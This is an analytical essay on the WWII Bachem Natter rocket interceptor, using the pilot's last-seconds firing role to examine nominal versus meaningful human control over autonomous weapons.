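# The Natter's pilot as final firing authority: nominal and meaningful human control over autonomous weapons

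## What the Natter was, and what human control over a weapon means

The Bachem Ba 349 Natter was a German rocket-powered interceptor of 1944–45, a wooden single-seater for use against Allied bomber formations. It never fought, so the combat mission described here is only the plan. The pilot was to lie on his back in an aircraft standing upright against a launch tower some 24 metres high. Four solid-fuel boosters and a liquid-fuel rocket engine would push it into a near-vertical climb, and an autopilot would steer it towards the bombers. In a February 1945 test with a dummy in the cockpit, the climb to about 20,000 feet took some forty seconds (Smithsonian magazine, *World War II’s Worst Airplane*). Near the bombers, the pilot was to take over the steering from the autopilot (the handover), throw off the plastic nose cover, line up on a target through a simple ring-and-bead sight and fire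 every rocket in the nose in one salvo. He would then dive, release the aircraft's nose section and come down by parachute, while the engine came down under another parachute for reuse. Gatland (1946), in *Rocket Propulsion*, thought the pilot might spend barely two minutes in the air before his parachute opened.

### Bachem, the ministry and Himmler

The Natter was designed in response to shortages. In February 1944 the Allies stepped up their bombing of German cities and aircraft factories. Both sides lost heavily in the air battles that followed, but only the Allies could replace their aircraft. By then the German air force, the Luftwaffe, was short of experienced pilots, suitable metals and safe runways, according to *The "Natter"*, an account of the aircraft by the German patent office (DPMA). In July the air ministry asked for a cheap fighter that would use no scarce materials. Erich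 Bachem submitted an unsolicited proposal in August. He was a former technical director of the aircraft maker Fieseler and now ran a parts company at Waldsee in southern Germany.

Wernher von Braun, who developed the V-2 missile, had proposed part of the idea earlier. He offered the ministry a vertically launched rocket interceptor in 1939 and again in 1941, and the ministry refused it both times. Von Braun's pilot would have glided home to land. Bachem eliminated the landing, which removed the need for an airfield and for most of a pilot's training.

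The ministry turned Bachem down too, so he went to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. According to Smithsonian magazine, he proposed that former furniture makers build the aircraft in poorly equipped shops and that pilots with minimal training steer them only for the last few seconds. Himmler ordered 150. The ministry, which did not want the SS taking over aviation, then reluctantly ordered 50 of its own. Defense Media Network's *Bachem Ba 349 Natter* dates the SS order to September 1944 and says the SS largely ran the project by December. It also places Bachem's meeting with Himmler in early 1944, which is hard to reconcile with a proposal dating from August. Gatland wrote in 1946 that the ministry held a competition and Bachem beat Heinkel, Junkers and Messerschmitt. But he was writing little more than a year after the war, and the later accounts agree that the ministry refused Bachem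 and that Himmler helped overturn the refusal.

Bachem's works built 36 of the 200 Natters on order, according to the usual figure, which goes back to Bachem himself. Luftfahrtmuseum Hannover's *Model of the Month October 2023* (2023) gives about 35, and Defense Media Network gives only 15 completed. The one vertical launch with a person aboard, on 1 March 1945, killed the test pilot, Lothar Sieber, in about a minute. DPMA mentions reports of further crewed tests, but Smithsonian magazine states that Sieber's was the only piloted launch. No Natter ever encountered a bomber, and the type never reached mass production or full operational service, as Luftwaffe Reviews' *Natter* (2020) confirms in its review of Brett Gooden's 536-page book, the fullest study of the aircraft.

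The Natter had a pilot because Bachem needed someone to aim it. German engineers were also working on unmanned anti-aircraft missiles, but problems with guidance and homing kept all of them out of service. A person could do the homing. The April 1946 issue of *Intelligence Bulletin*, whose report appears in Lone Sentry's *Bachem Ba 349 Natter*, used the term "piloted rocket", and Defense Media Network suggests "a surface-to-air missile with a cockpit". Both descriptions fit this reasoning. Nothing in these accounts indicates that Bachem, Himmler or the ministry included a pilot so that somebody could reconsider the attack.

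### What an autopilot could do in 1944

The device could do less than the word "autopilot" now suggests. The National Museum of the US Air Force's *Honeywell C-1 Autopilot* describes an American example of the type, which consisted essentially of two spinning gyroscopes. A spinning gyroscope tends to keep its direction in space, so when the aircraft tilts or turns around it, the angle between the two changes. One gyroscope detected roll and pitch, and the other detected yaw. Electrical signals went to servos, small motors that moved the control surfaces until the aircraft was back in the correct orientation. The C-1 could hold an aircraft straight and level or take it through gentle manoeuvres.

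Such an autopilot measured only the aircraft's own position and had no sensor pointing outwards. It would hold a course towards a bomber formation or an empty sky in the same way, because it could not recognise either. The course would lead to a target only if a person or another instrument had set it correctly. Under the plan Gatland describes for the Natter, a radar predictor on the ground was to supply the figures through an electrical link that broke at take-off. The autopilot would then hold the pre-set course until the pilot took over and corrected for the bombers' movements since take-off.

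The automatic part of the Natter's flight was to end before the attack began, whereas American bomber crews let the autopilot fly the aircraft during the attack itself. *WAR SECRET OUT*, a news report from New York in September 1943, compared the autopilot to an "artificial tripod" that held the aircraft steady while the bombs fell. The bombardier still chose the aiming point, and because the bombsight and autopilot were linked, he could make small course corrections himself on the final approach, as the National Museum of the US Air Force's *Bombing as a Technical Problem* explains. In both cases a person found the target, since no equipment on board could.

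### Autonomous weapons and the loop

Some modern weapons can do that last job. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This is a working definition. Governments and lawyers have argued for years over how to define the term, and *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control*, an Australian Army article, reported that no definition had general agreement when the article appeared. Some definitions depend on the disputed idea of human control. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) defines fully autonomous weapons as ones that would select and engage targets "without meaningful human control". Under that definition, people who disagree about what control requires will also disagree about which weapons are autonomous.

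*Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a briefing for diplomats in Geneva by the British campaign group Article 36, uses the sensor-fused artillery shell as an example. A commander chooses an area and fires the shell over it. Its sensors then search the area for something that fits a stored description, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the shell strikes the first match. A tractor or a school bus also has a hot engine, and the commander has no further control over what the shell hits.

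A person firing the shell chooses the area and the moment, and the shell's sensors select the object to hit. In the Natter, by contrast, the ground crew and autopilot would bring the aircraft to roughly the right piece of sky, and the pilot would choose the bomber. The Natter was therefore not an autonomous weapon system, even though a machine was to do most of its flying. A weapon can have automatic flight without automatic target selection, or the reverse.

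Writers on autonomous weapons usually sort human roles by their relation to "the loop", the repeating cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. A person *in the loop* must approve each attack, while a person *on the loop* watches and can stop an attack. When people are *out of the loop* (some authors write "off"), nobody takes part after activation, and humans influence the weapon only through its programming and the decision to switch it on.

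### A firing act and a veto

Being in the loop can feel much like being on it, because in both cases the person sits in front of a button and can say no. But if the person does nothing, a weapon with a human in the loop does not fire, while one with a human on the loop can go ahead and attack.

Suppose two anti-missile batteries have the same radar and the same operator. The first fires only if she presses a button. The second fires ten seconds after an alarm unless she presses a button to stop it. Of a hundred alarms, ninety are for real missiles and ten are for harmless aircraft. She judges correctly whenever she has time, but she runs out of time on 30% of each kind, which is 27 missiles and three aircraft. In the other seventy cases, the two batteries do the same thing. In these thirty, the first battery doesn't fire, so the 27 missiles get through and the three aircraft are left alone.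 The second battery fires at all 27 missiles and all three aircraft.

The operator of the first battery performs a *firing act*, an action without which the weapon does not fire. The operator of the second holds a *veto*, the power to stop an attack that otherwise goes ahead. Neither is better in every setting. A captain with missiles coming in may reasonably prefer the veto, because hesitating could lose the ship. But the choice between them determines who suffers when the operator is inattentive, confused or out of time, and the less time there is, the more often the default applies.

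Under the plan for the Natter, the pilot had to fire the rockets himself. Gatland describes two buttons on the bulkhead in front of the pilot, one to fire the rockets and one to eject. Nothing in his description would have fired the rockets automatically. If the pilot had blacked out during the climb, the Natter would presumably have flown on until its fuel ran out and then crashed with all its rockets still in the nose.

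People still often call a role like this a veto, since anyone whose consent is necessary can block an action by withholding it. That is harmless in ordinary speech, but in discussions of weapons it blurs the one feature that separates the two batteries. Specialists tend to keep the word for the second. *A Meaningful Floor for Meaningful Human Control*, a paper on the law of autonomous weapons, uses "veto" for the person on the loop. By that usage the Natter's pilot was in the loop, and his position was stronger than a veto-holder's, because if he did nothing, no attack took place.

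### Why "human control" needed an adjective

Requiring a person to fire a weapon guarantees that someone acts, but not that the person knows enough to decide or has a real chance to refuse. The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a complaint about British policy and was an attempt to close that gap.

In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence's own 2011 doctrine note had described an unmanned aircraft that would search an area, report what it found and wait for a human to authorise an attack. But according to the note, it would then be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, and this would be legal provided the system properly assessed the requirements of the law. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), which Boillot (2013) posted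 on the group's website on 19 April, set the two statements side by side. It objected that somebody always sets some of a weapon's parameters, so an unqualified promise of "human control" could cover almost any machine. The group called instead for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". One of its conditions was that a human operator should take a positive action to start an attack, which amounts to a firing act.

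The wording spread quickly. IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines* reports that at the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Article 36's director, Thomas Nash, urged the government to adopt it. IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group* reports that Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, told the Human Rights Council that people must keep "meaningful control over weapons of war".

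Article 36 explained the worry behind the phrase most plainly in its briefing of November 2013. It argued that having a person in or on the loop does not ensure control if that person simply presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. That person performs a firing act, since nothing fires without the press, but a mechanism that pressed the button whenever the light came on would produce the same attacks. A later briefing, Article 36 (2015), likewise said that control has to be more than pressing a button on a computer's instruction. A person has only *nominal control* when their role exists in the procedure but gives them little chance of changing what the weapon does.

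The phrase "meaningful human control" is much more widely accepted than any one account of what it means. As the phrase spread, people often dropped its ending, "over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that people were applying it to things as different as whole weapon systems, certain functions of a weapon, and single attacks. *A Meaningful Floor for Meaningful Human Control* describes three imaginary states that all endorse the principle. One requires informed human approval of every action, another requires only oversight and a veto, and the third considers the original programming sufficient control.

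The Natter's pilot is a hard case for any of these readings. He was to sight a bomber and aim for himself, not just press a button on cue. But other people would have chosen the moment of launch and the course, and a gyroscope would have held him to that course. His decision window, the time between the handover and the last useful moment to fire, would have lasted seconds, at the end of a flight he had minimal training to make. Does a person who enters an attack that late, but holds the only trigger, control the weapon, or does he just complete what others started?

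## What the ground crew and the autopilot settled before the pilot took over

For the first ten seconds after launch, the pilot's controls would not move. Accounts differ on how soon after that he could have intervened. The test flights left much of the sequence untried.

### The launch order

The ground crew was to choose when to launch. According to Fantasy of Flight's *1944 Bachem Natter Viper*, the launch would come when enemy bomber formations appeared in the area. Going Postal's *Erich Bachem*, a blog history of the designer, also describes ground staff launching the aircraft with the pilot as a passenger. Leon Kay writes, in a profile reprinted in Indiana Military's *Bachem Ba 349B Natter*, that the air force planned to divide Germany into geographical boxes, each with its own interceptors, which would rise as the bombers passed overhead. The first operational Natter site, in a wood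 beside the Stuttgart–Munich autobahn, had three launch pads at the corners of a triangle with 120-metre sides. American tanks reached the area in April 1945, before anyone had launched from the site.

To launch the Natter, the ground crew also had to forecast where the bombers would be when it reached them. At 300 km/h, a round figure for a loaded heavy bomber, a formation covers five kilometres in a minute, and the Natter would need most of a minute to reach it. In Gatland's version of the plan, the radar predictor on the ground would calculate the bombers' future position before take-off. But if the formation turned by 20 degrees just as the Natter left the tower, the bombers would be about 1.7 kilometres from the predicted spot after a minute. The Natter had little fuel for correcting its course. Smithsonian magazine gives about 80 seconds of powered flight for the whole mission.

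Nobody could take back the launch order once the boosters were burning, because solid-fuel rockets of this kind have no throttle or off switch. The main engine had a throttle, but the boosters supplied most of the thrust at take-off. Whoever gave the order would therefore already have judged that the aircraft overhead were enemy bombers and worth using a Natter against. The pilot would leave the ground because of that judgement, even if he later disagreed with it.

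### The first ten seconds

The main engine was to build up thrust before the four boosters fired. Rails on the tower would guide the wingtips and the lower tail fin for about 17 metres. According to Kay, the pilot's controls would stay locked during this phase. After about ten seconds the boosters would burn out, explosive bolts would throw them off, and the controls would unlock.

The push on the pilot would have been strong but bearable. Smithsonian magazine gives 2.2 G for the one crewed launch, and Bachem put it at 3 G. An estimated thrust of 6,500 kilograms on an aircraft weighing about 2,230 kilograms works out at 2.9 G, which is close to Bachem's figure. (Going Postal gives the thrust as 6,500 pounds. That would produce only about 1.3 G, so the unit is probably a slip.)

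Even at 3 G, the Natter would have left the tower slowly for an aircraft, since these accelerations give a speed of only 70 to 90 km/h over 17 metres of rail. According to Fantasy of Flight, the Natter handled very well in glide tests down to 125 mph (about 200 km/h). It would have needed three to five seconds to reach that speed, and until then too little air would have flowed over the fins for them to steer well.

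The aircraft's balance was also different during the launch. In the crewed glider trials, its centre of gravity lay between 20 and 34% of the way from the front edge of the wing to the back. The four heavy boosters at the tail would move it back to 65%, and it would jump forward to 22% when they fell away. An aircraft with its weight as far back as 65% tends to turn tail-first, so Bachem's engineers added large auxiliary tail fins that would drop off with the boosters. For the operational version, they also put vanes in the main engine's exhaust, as on the V-2, to help steer the aircraft at low speed.

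A pilot could have done very little about any of this in ten seconds, so locking the controls took away almost nothing useful and kept him from making matters worse.

### Steering the climb

After the boosters had gone, the autopilot was to steer, but accounts differ on where its course would come from. Gatland writes that the ground crew would set it before launch, while Smithsonian magazine and Kay describe radio guidance from the ground during the climb. Some engineers also considered a guide beam, as used in some V-2 launches. This is a narrow radio beam that a receiver on board uses to detect any drift to one side.

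Bachem's team could have combined these methods, since a radio signal can change the course that the gyroscopes hold. Without a radio link, the course would have been fixed before launch, and nobody could have corrected it until the pilot took over. A link would have let a controller on the ground redirect the Natter if the bombers turned. The controller could in principle also have steered it away from the bombers if the launch turned out to be a mistake, but neither Smithsonian magazine nor Kay describes any plan to use the link that way.

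In either case, the handover would have come about half a minute to a minute after launch. Lone Sentry's *Bachem Ba349 Natter* (2007), which reproduces captions from the American *Intelligence Bulletin*, gives a climbing speed of 435 mph, or about 38,000 feet a minute. Kay puts the bombers at 20,000 to 30,000 feet, which the Natter would reach at that speed in 32 to 47 seconds, plus a little time to accelerate. Going Postal gives about 60 seconds for the climb.

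### Could the pilot take over early?

Kay writes that the pilot "could assume manual control at any time", but in other accounts he waits until the aircraft is near its target. A December 1945 report in *Air News*, reprinted by Indiana Military, describes the Natter as a controlled missile until it was within a mile of its target. Military History Matters' *Back to the drawing board* also has the autopilot bring the aircraft close to a bomber before the pilot does anything. The *Intelligence Bulletin* caption says he assumed control "after the missile was airborne", which would fit either version.

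These accounts are probably compatible. Kay mentions the option only after describing how the boosters fall away and the controls come free, so "any time" can hardly include the first ten seconds. He then says, as the others do, that the pilot took control at the bombers' altitude. He seems to mean that the equipment allowed the pilot to take over from about ten seconds after launch, while the others describe the plan, which was for him to wait until he was near the bombers. But Kay was writing decades later and gives no source for the remark, so the early override is likely but not established.

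Being able to take over from the autopilot during the climb would probably have helped the pilot little. He did not need that ability to prevent an attack, since no rocket would leave the nose unless he fired. He might have used it to correct a bad course, but he would have had trouble recognising the error, because he had minimal instruments and would see only sky or cloud, not a formation several kilometres away. The controller on the ground had better information about the bombers. Flying by hand would also have meant steering a rocket aircraft accurately while it was still gaining speed, and Bachem was recruiting pilots who had never learned to do that.

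The pilot's best reason to take over would have been to save himself from a malfunctioning Natter, but the escape system was meant for the end of a mission. He had to open the canopy, undo his belt, free his feet from the pedals, unlock and tilt the control column, and pull a lever to release the nose. He was supposed to do this in a steady glide, at about 3,000 metres in some accounts and 4,500 feet (1,400 metres) in others. A pilot who broke off early would have had to do it with plenty of dangerous fuel still on board. In the February 1945 test, the fuel left after a full climb was enough to destroy the fuselage when it landed.

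By taking over early, the pilot could have ended the flight and, with luck, survived, but he would rarely have improved the aim of the attack.

### The uncrewed launches

Bachem's team first tried a vertical launch without a pilot on 18 December 1944, but the Natter stuck halfway up the tower and burned. Four days later another, M16, launched successfully on its boosters alone because no main engine had arrived.

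Writers disagree sharply about the launches that followed. Smithsonian magazine describes Natters flying off course, blowing up and "generally behaving atrociously". Kay counts ten more successes after December, and Military History Matters also reports that the uncrewed trials went well. Bachem counted only twelve Natters used in uncrewed vertical launches up to April 1945. If that total includes the December failure and M16, Kay's count would mean that all ten other launches succeeded. That is hard to believe, because the boosters varied in thrust and burning time and sometimes exploded. Perhaps Kay's source counted any Natter that cleared the tower as a success.

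Uneven thrust from the boosters was a particular danger to this design. The four boosters sat around the tail, so if one pushed harder or burned longer than the others, it would swing the nose to one side. In the first few seconds the fins were too weak to push it back. An autopilot could detect the swing sooner than a person, but it could only correct it with the same fins.

### M22 and the question of the autopilot

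On 25 February 1945 the team launched M22, the first Natter with its main engine installed, with a dummy in the cockpit. It was the programme's most complete test. The aircraft left the tower cleanly and climbed, the nose section separated as intended, and the dummy came down safely under its parachute. The fuselage descended under two parachutes and blew up on the ground. Kay counts the engine as recovered, but Military History Matters also reports the explosion.

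Sources disagree about whether an autopilot flew M22. According to Smithsonian magazine, the aircraft climbed for ten seconds, then a ground radio sent steering guidance to the autopilot, and the climb continued for another thirty seconds. Military History Matters reports that before the crewed launch of M23 four days later, the autopilot for the first part of the flight "had still not been installed". Other histories agree, and describe a control-column lock that Bachem's team devised after that launch for use until the autopilot entered the test programme. If the autopilot came in only after M23, M22 can't have flown under it.

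Bachem's own testimony partly supports the opposite view. His paper on the problems of vertical take-off, *Einige grundsätzliche probleme des Senkrechtstarts* (Bachem, 1952), reports on launches of "pilotless, gyro-controlled missiles". So according to the man who ran the project, a gyroscopic device steered at least some of the uncrewed Natters. The abstract does not name M22 or mention radio. Going Postal identifies the device as a Siemens gyroscopic control system and calls it proven and reliable, which is too favourable given how the other launches went.

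Both accounts could be right if M22 carried a simple gyroscopic stabiliser, enough to keep it pointing upwards, but not yet the full autopilot meant for operations. This is a guess, though it would explain why one writer reports automatic steering on a flight that another dates to before the autopilot existed.

The conflict matters less for the pilot's role than it might seem. Even in Smithsonian magazine's version, M22 had no bomber to intercept, and its flight showed only that a Natter could climb to 20,000 feet and separate into its sections in the right order. The hardest part was for a ground crew to bring one within a mile of a moving formation, pointed in a useful direction, at the moment the pilot was due to take over, and nobody showed that this could be done.

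### Sieber's flight

Himmler wanted a crewed launch as soon as possible after M22, but Bachem wanted more time. According to DPMA, Berlin put pressure on Bachem. On 1 March, Lothar Sieber, an experienced 22-year-old test pilot, climbed into M23.

The flight had no working autopilot. Military History Matters says none had been installed, which is the better-supported account. Going Postal, a blog, claims that Sieber insisted on having the automatic guidance switched off, which would mean that the only person ever to ride a Natter off its tower chose to steer it himself. Willy Fiedler, the head of development, had advised Sieber to roll the aircraft half over if it started to turn upside down during the climb. This would put him in a steep climb and make it easier to get his bearings.

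The main engine reached full thrust and the boosters fired at 11.00, according to Pilot's Post's *First Flight of the Bachem Ba 349 Natter* (2025). M23 rose straight for 100 to 150 metres and then curved over onto its back, about 30 degrees from the vertical. At around 500 metres the canopy flew off. The aircraft kept climbing at a shallow angle into low cloud, reached perhaps 1,500 metres, and dived into the ground some seven kilometres from the tower. Fiedler thought the engine had stopped after about 15 seconds, but Karl Mielenhausen of the ground crew remembered it still running on impact.

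Investigators and historians have proposed several causes, and DPMA considers the crash never fully explained. The best-known theory concerns the canopy, which was found near the launch site with the tip of its latch bent, as if it had not been fully closed. The pilot's headrest was fixed to the inside of the canopy, so when the canopy came off, Sieber's head would have snapped back about 25 centimetres against a wooden bulkhead. That could have knocked him out or broken his neck. This would explain why he did not escape, but not why the flight went wrong, because the Natter had already turned onto its back several hundred metres lower.

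Bachem suspected that, at that earlier moment, the acceleration had pressed Sieber back and made him pull the control column unintentionally. Pulling the column raises the nose, which in a vertical climb tips the aircraft onto its back, as witnesses saw. This theory fits well with the canopy theory, which would explain the silence afterwards.

In 1998, excavators dug up the remains of a booster at the crash site. One of the four had never come off, although Mielenhausen remembered them all detaching as planned. Going Postal points out that the stuck booster would have unbalanced the aircraft and covered the hatch of the braking parachute, so Sieber might not have got out even if he was conscious. But the turn began only three to five seconds after ignition, when all four boosters should still have been burning, so the stuck booster cannot have caused it unless it was also pushing unevenly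 from the start.

Other explanations have less support. Sieber may have opened the canopy because of fumes, which had troubled pilots of the Me 163 rocket fighter, or he may have fainted and fallen against it as the aircraft rolled. Going Postal suggests that he lost his bearings in the cloud and pulled back while upside down, but that can only have happened after the first turn. Bachem's involuntary pull is the simplest explanation of how the trouble began, though nobody could test it, and uneven thrust would have looked much the same from the ground.

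### Why Bachem wanted the pilot to wait

The crash strengthened Bachem's view that both the take-off and the flight towards the bombers should be fully automatic. If he was right about the control column, the acceleration moved Sieber's arm and the aircraft responded as if he had meant it. Better training would not reliably prevent that, and the pilots Bachem had in mind would have had far less training than Sieber. An autopilot would not be subject to these involuntary movements.

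The evidence for this conclusion was thin. M23 showed that a crewed launch without an autopilot could go fatally wrong, but not that an automatic launch would have succeeded. Earlier uncrewed Natters had failed in many ways, and if a booster caused the M23 failure, an autopilot might not have saved the aircraft.

In response to both main theories, Bachem's team strengthened the canopy latch and moved the headrest to the back of the cockpit. Until the autopilot was ready, a lock would hold the control column still during the climb, and the pilot would remove it himself. Some accounts put this at 1,000 metres or above, slightly higher than the point where the boosters would have burned out. Going Postal gives the bombers' height instead. The remaining launches carried no pilot, so no one ever rode a Natter through an automatic climb or took over from an autopilot at the end of one.

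Bachem was trying to keep his pilots alive and his aircraft pointing upwards, not to work out how much say a person should have over an attack. But the safer he made the climb by this method, the later the pilot's part in the mission would begin. The plan divided the decisions as follows, with times counted from the firing of the boosters.

| Decision | Who or what was to decide | When |
|---|---|---|
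| Whether and when to launch | Ground crew | Before launch |
| Where to intercept the bombers | Ground crew, with a radar predictor in Gatland's account | Before launch |
| Path off the tower | Rails and locked controls | First 10 seconds |
| Corrections during the climb | Autopilot, with radio commands from the ground in some accounts | From 10 seconds to handover |
| Whether to take over early | Pilot, if Kay is right | From 10 seconds to handover |
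| When to take over near the bombers | Pilot | About 30 to 60 seconds |
| Which bomber to aim at, and whether to fire | Pilot | After handover |

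## What the pilot could see, decide and refuse in the last seconds

The pilot was to take over 1.5 to 3 kilometres from the bombers, according to *Bachem Ba 349 Natter* on the hobby site Coletti's Combat Aircraft. The site is not very reliable, since it also reports three successful crewed launches after Sieber's fatal one. But its lower figure is close to the one mile (1.6 kilometres) in the *Air News* report that Indiana Military reprints.

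### From the handover to the dive

The pilot first had to find a bomber. Gatland writes that the ground station would radio him the bombers' course to help him manoeuvre. Accounts differ on his position relative to them. According to Going Postal, the autopilot would bring him close to and above the formation. An encyclopedia entry that Indiana Military also reprints puts him above and in front, where he would switch off the autopilot and push the nose down into a gliding attack. The same entry describes an earlier scheme in which the Natter fired on the way up and then flew over the bombers.

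Once a bomber had been chosen, the pilot was to set off explosive bolts that threw off the clear plastic nose cone and uncovered the rockets. The rockets were fixed to point straight ahead, so he had to aim by steering the whole aircraft. His sight was a ring and a bead, one in front of the other. When he saw the bead in the middle of the ring and the bomber behind both, the nose was pointing at the bomber. The sight did not correct for distance or for the bomber's movement, so he had to judge the distance from how much of the ring the bomber filled and, if the bomber was crossing his path, aim ahead of it by eye.

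The pilot would then press a button to fire all the rockets, and dive away. Gatland writes that the pilot could no longer control the aircraft after firing, because losing the rockets shifted its centre of gravity. The rockets were certainly heavy enough to matter, since a full load of 33 of the smaller type, at 3.85 kilograms each according to Weapons and Warfare, weighed 127 kilograms, and the empty aircraft weighed about 880 kilograms. But in most other accounts the pilot dives and then levels off to escape, which would be hard in an uncontrollable aircraft. Bachem's team probably never found out whether the pilot would lose control, because Smithsonian magazine reports that they could not risk real rockets on test flights and meant to carry small cement blocks instead.

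### Why all the rockets went at once

The Natter's usual load was either 24 Föhn rockets (73 mm) or 33 R4M rockets (55 mm), though early proposals had only 19 R4Ms. Bachem's team also considered guns, including the SG 119, a cluster of 30 mm barrels. Silverhawk Author's *Warplanes of Germany* describes 42 barrels in six groups of seven, while Coletti's *Combat Aircraft* gives 49 and calls them rockets. Coletti adds that the team abandoned both the SG 119 and a 40-round automatic cannon after explosions in ground tests, because the gas from firing could not escape properly. Some versions were to have two MK 108 cannon. Gatland lists these as an addition to the rockets, but other writers treat them as an alternative that was only proposed.

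A cannon would have changed the pilot's job slightly, because he could have fired a short burst, seen where it went, and then corrected his aim or stopped. With the rockets, he had one press of a button and could not recall any of them.

The Natter fired its rockets in a salvo because they were unguided. Each would probably miss, but one hit was thought to be enough. Going Postal says this of the Föhn, and Weapons and Warfare says it of the R4M against a B-17, the main American heavy bomber in the raids. Suppose each rocket has a 5% chance of hitting, independently of the others. The chance of at least one hit is then 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%, with 24 rockets and about 82% with 33. In practice the misses would not be independent, because if the pilot pointed the nose at empty air, the whole salvo would go there. The salvo made up for the rockets' scatter and for small errors of aim, but not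 for large ones.

The pilot also had no reason to save any rockets, since he would not get a second pass. Under Bachem's first scheme, he was to fire, climb above the bombers, then swoop back and ram one, bailing out just before impact. Defense Media Network notes that this idea was short-lived. After it was dropped, the pilot could attack only with the salvo.

The rockets' range is better documented than the distance at which the pilot should have fired them. DPMA gives the Föhn a range of about 1,200 metres, but it was originally a ground weapon for use against low-flying aircraft, and a rocket can fly much further than it can reliably hit a target. The figures for the R4M come from the Me 262, a German jet fighter that did carry it into combat. Osprey Publishing's *The Me 262 and R4M Air-to-Air Rocket* reports an expected success rate of 80% at 500 to 600 metres, and according to the website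 IRGON, Me 262 pilots fired from 500 metres.

### How many seconds he had

The length of the decision window follows from a simple formula:

t = (handover distance − firing distance) / closing speed

The closing speed, the rate at which the gap between the two aircraft shrinks, is the Natter's speed minus the bomber's in an attack from behind and the sum of the two speeds in a head-on attack. If a Natter flying at 800 km/h (222 metres per second) fires its salvo 600 metres from a bomber flying at about 290 km/h (80 metres per second), the gap is closing at 142 metres per second from behind or 302 metres per second head-on.

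| Handover distance | Window from behind | Window head-on |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 m | 17 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 1,600 m (one mile) | 7 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 1,500 m | 6 seconds | 3 seconds |

The handover distances come from the two accounts above. Gatland gives some support for the Natter's speed, with an average of 495 mph (797 km/h) for the later B version. The Natter might have been going faster, as he also gives maximum speeds of 540 mph for the first version and 621 mph (1,000 km/h) for the B. At 1,000 km/h, the time available in an approach from behind would shrink to about 12 seconds for the longest handover and 4.5 for the shortest.

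The bomber's speed is an assumption, but figures for the Me 262 allow a rough check. Luftwaffe Lovers (2015), a blog, puts the jet's head-on closing speed against American bombers at about 320 metres per second. If the jet was flying at 540 mph (241 metres per second), the top speed that Weapons and Warfare gives, the bomber was flying at about 79 metres per second. The bomber's exact speed does not change the answer much. Against a bomber flying at 100 metres per second, the windows from behind would be about 20 and 7 seconds.

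The firing distance of 600 metres is also an assumption, borrowed from the R4M on the Me 262, and it matters more when the pilot takes over late. If he took over at 1,500 metres and fired Föhn rockets at their full range of 1,200, he would have about two seconds before firing if he approached from behind, and one if he approached head-on. According to Warbirds Resource Group's *Messerschmitt Me 262*, the jet's pilots had to break away at 200 metres to avoid a collision. If a Natter pilot waited until 200 metres to fire instead of 600, he would gain nearly three seconds from behind, or just over one head-on, at some risk to his life.

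These times cover the whole job, and aiming would take up much of them. Suppose the pilot needed six seconds: two to find and choose a bomber, one to jettison the nose cone and three to bring the sight onto his target and steady it. After a handover at 1,500 metres, he would have only those six seconds if he approached from behind, and three if he approached head-on. Only the longest handover would leave him appreciable time to think about anything else.

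If the autopilot had not already turned the Natter towards the bombers by the handover, the pilot could spend most of his available time turning it himself. Going from a vertical climb to level flight at 800 km/h takes about nine seconds, even at 4 G.

The Me 262 gives some idea of how hard the shooting would have been. Luftwaffe Lovers describes the jet's head-on closing speed as too high for accurate fire, and the Natter's would have been only slightly lower. Even from behind, the Me 262 closed too fast for its short-ranged cannon. Its pilots could at least return to base and use the experience on later flights.

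In November 1946 Gatland listed errors in sighting at high speed among the weaknesses of the German rocket fighters, but he exempted the Natter on the grounds that it was essentially a piloted missile. This is unconvincing, because a guided missile can correct its course until it hits, while the Natter's pilot could correct only until he fired. After that, his rockets were as unguided as cannon shells, and he had aimed them at much the same closing speed as the pilots of the other rocket fighters. The spread of the salvo would have helped him hit the target.

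### What he could see

A B-17 had a wingspan of about 32 metres. From directly behind at 3,000 metres, it would look 0.6 degrees wide, slightly wider than the full moon. At 1,500 metres it would look 1.2 degrees wide, and at 600 metres about 3 degrees, or two fingers at arm's length. In clear air, the pilot could recognise a large four-engined aircraft at these distances, and a formation of them would be hard to mistake for anything the Luftwaffe was flying in 1945.

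The pilot could probably have told whether there were heavy bombers in front of him, which the autopilot could not do. In that respect his presence added a real check. If the ground crew had sent him after the wrong aircraft, or if the bombers had turned and left empty sky, he would have had some chance of noticing. He might have spotted the formation shortly before he took over from the autopilot, since he could look out while it steered.

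He could have learned little beyond that. The radio messages Gatland describes concerned the bombers' course. He could not fly alongside to look at markings or damage, as the pilot of an ordinary fighter sometimes could. In cloud or at night he would have had no way to detect the target, because he had only his eyes.

### What was left for him to choose

The pilot had three real choices after the handover: which bomber to attack, when to fire, and whether to fire at all. He had more choice of bomber than the short times suggest, but he had to choose early. At 1,500 metres, a bomber 200 metres to the side of the one straight ahead is less than 8 degrees off the nose, and he could have turned that far in a second or two. At 600 metres, the same bomber is 18 degrees off the nose, and he would have been too close to turn, settle and aim again.

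He also had limited choice about when to fire. If he fired too soon, the rockets would spread too widely or drop short, and if he waited too long, he would overshoot or collide. At 142 metres per second, closing from 600 to 200 metres takes less than three seconds.

Other people had already decided that there would be an attack, where it would happen, and against which formation. The pilot could not postpone it, because the climb would have used up most of the first version's fuel. The B version might in principle have given him time for a slower approach or another look. Gatland reports that its engine had a second, smaller chamber for cruising, which could extend powered flight to four and a half minutes with careful use. But Bachem completed only a few B versions, and none of the accounts describes a plan to use the extra time this way.

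### What it would have cost to refuse

The pilot could refuse to fire by not pressing the button. Whether or not he fired, he would have to bail out and lose the aircraft, because the Natter had no landing gear. He might even have been slightly safer if he turned away early, before he came within range of the bombers' guns, although Gatland considered the armoured Natter almost invulnerable to them. But he would then have had to release a nose section still full of live rockets.

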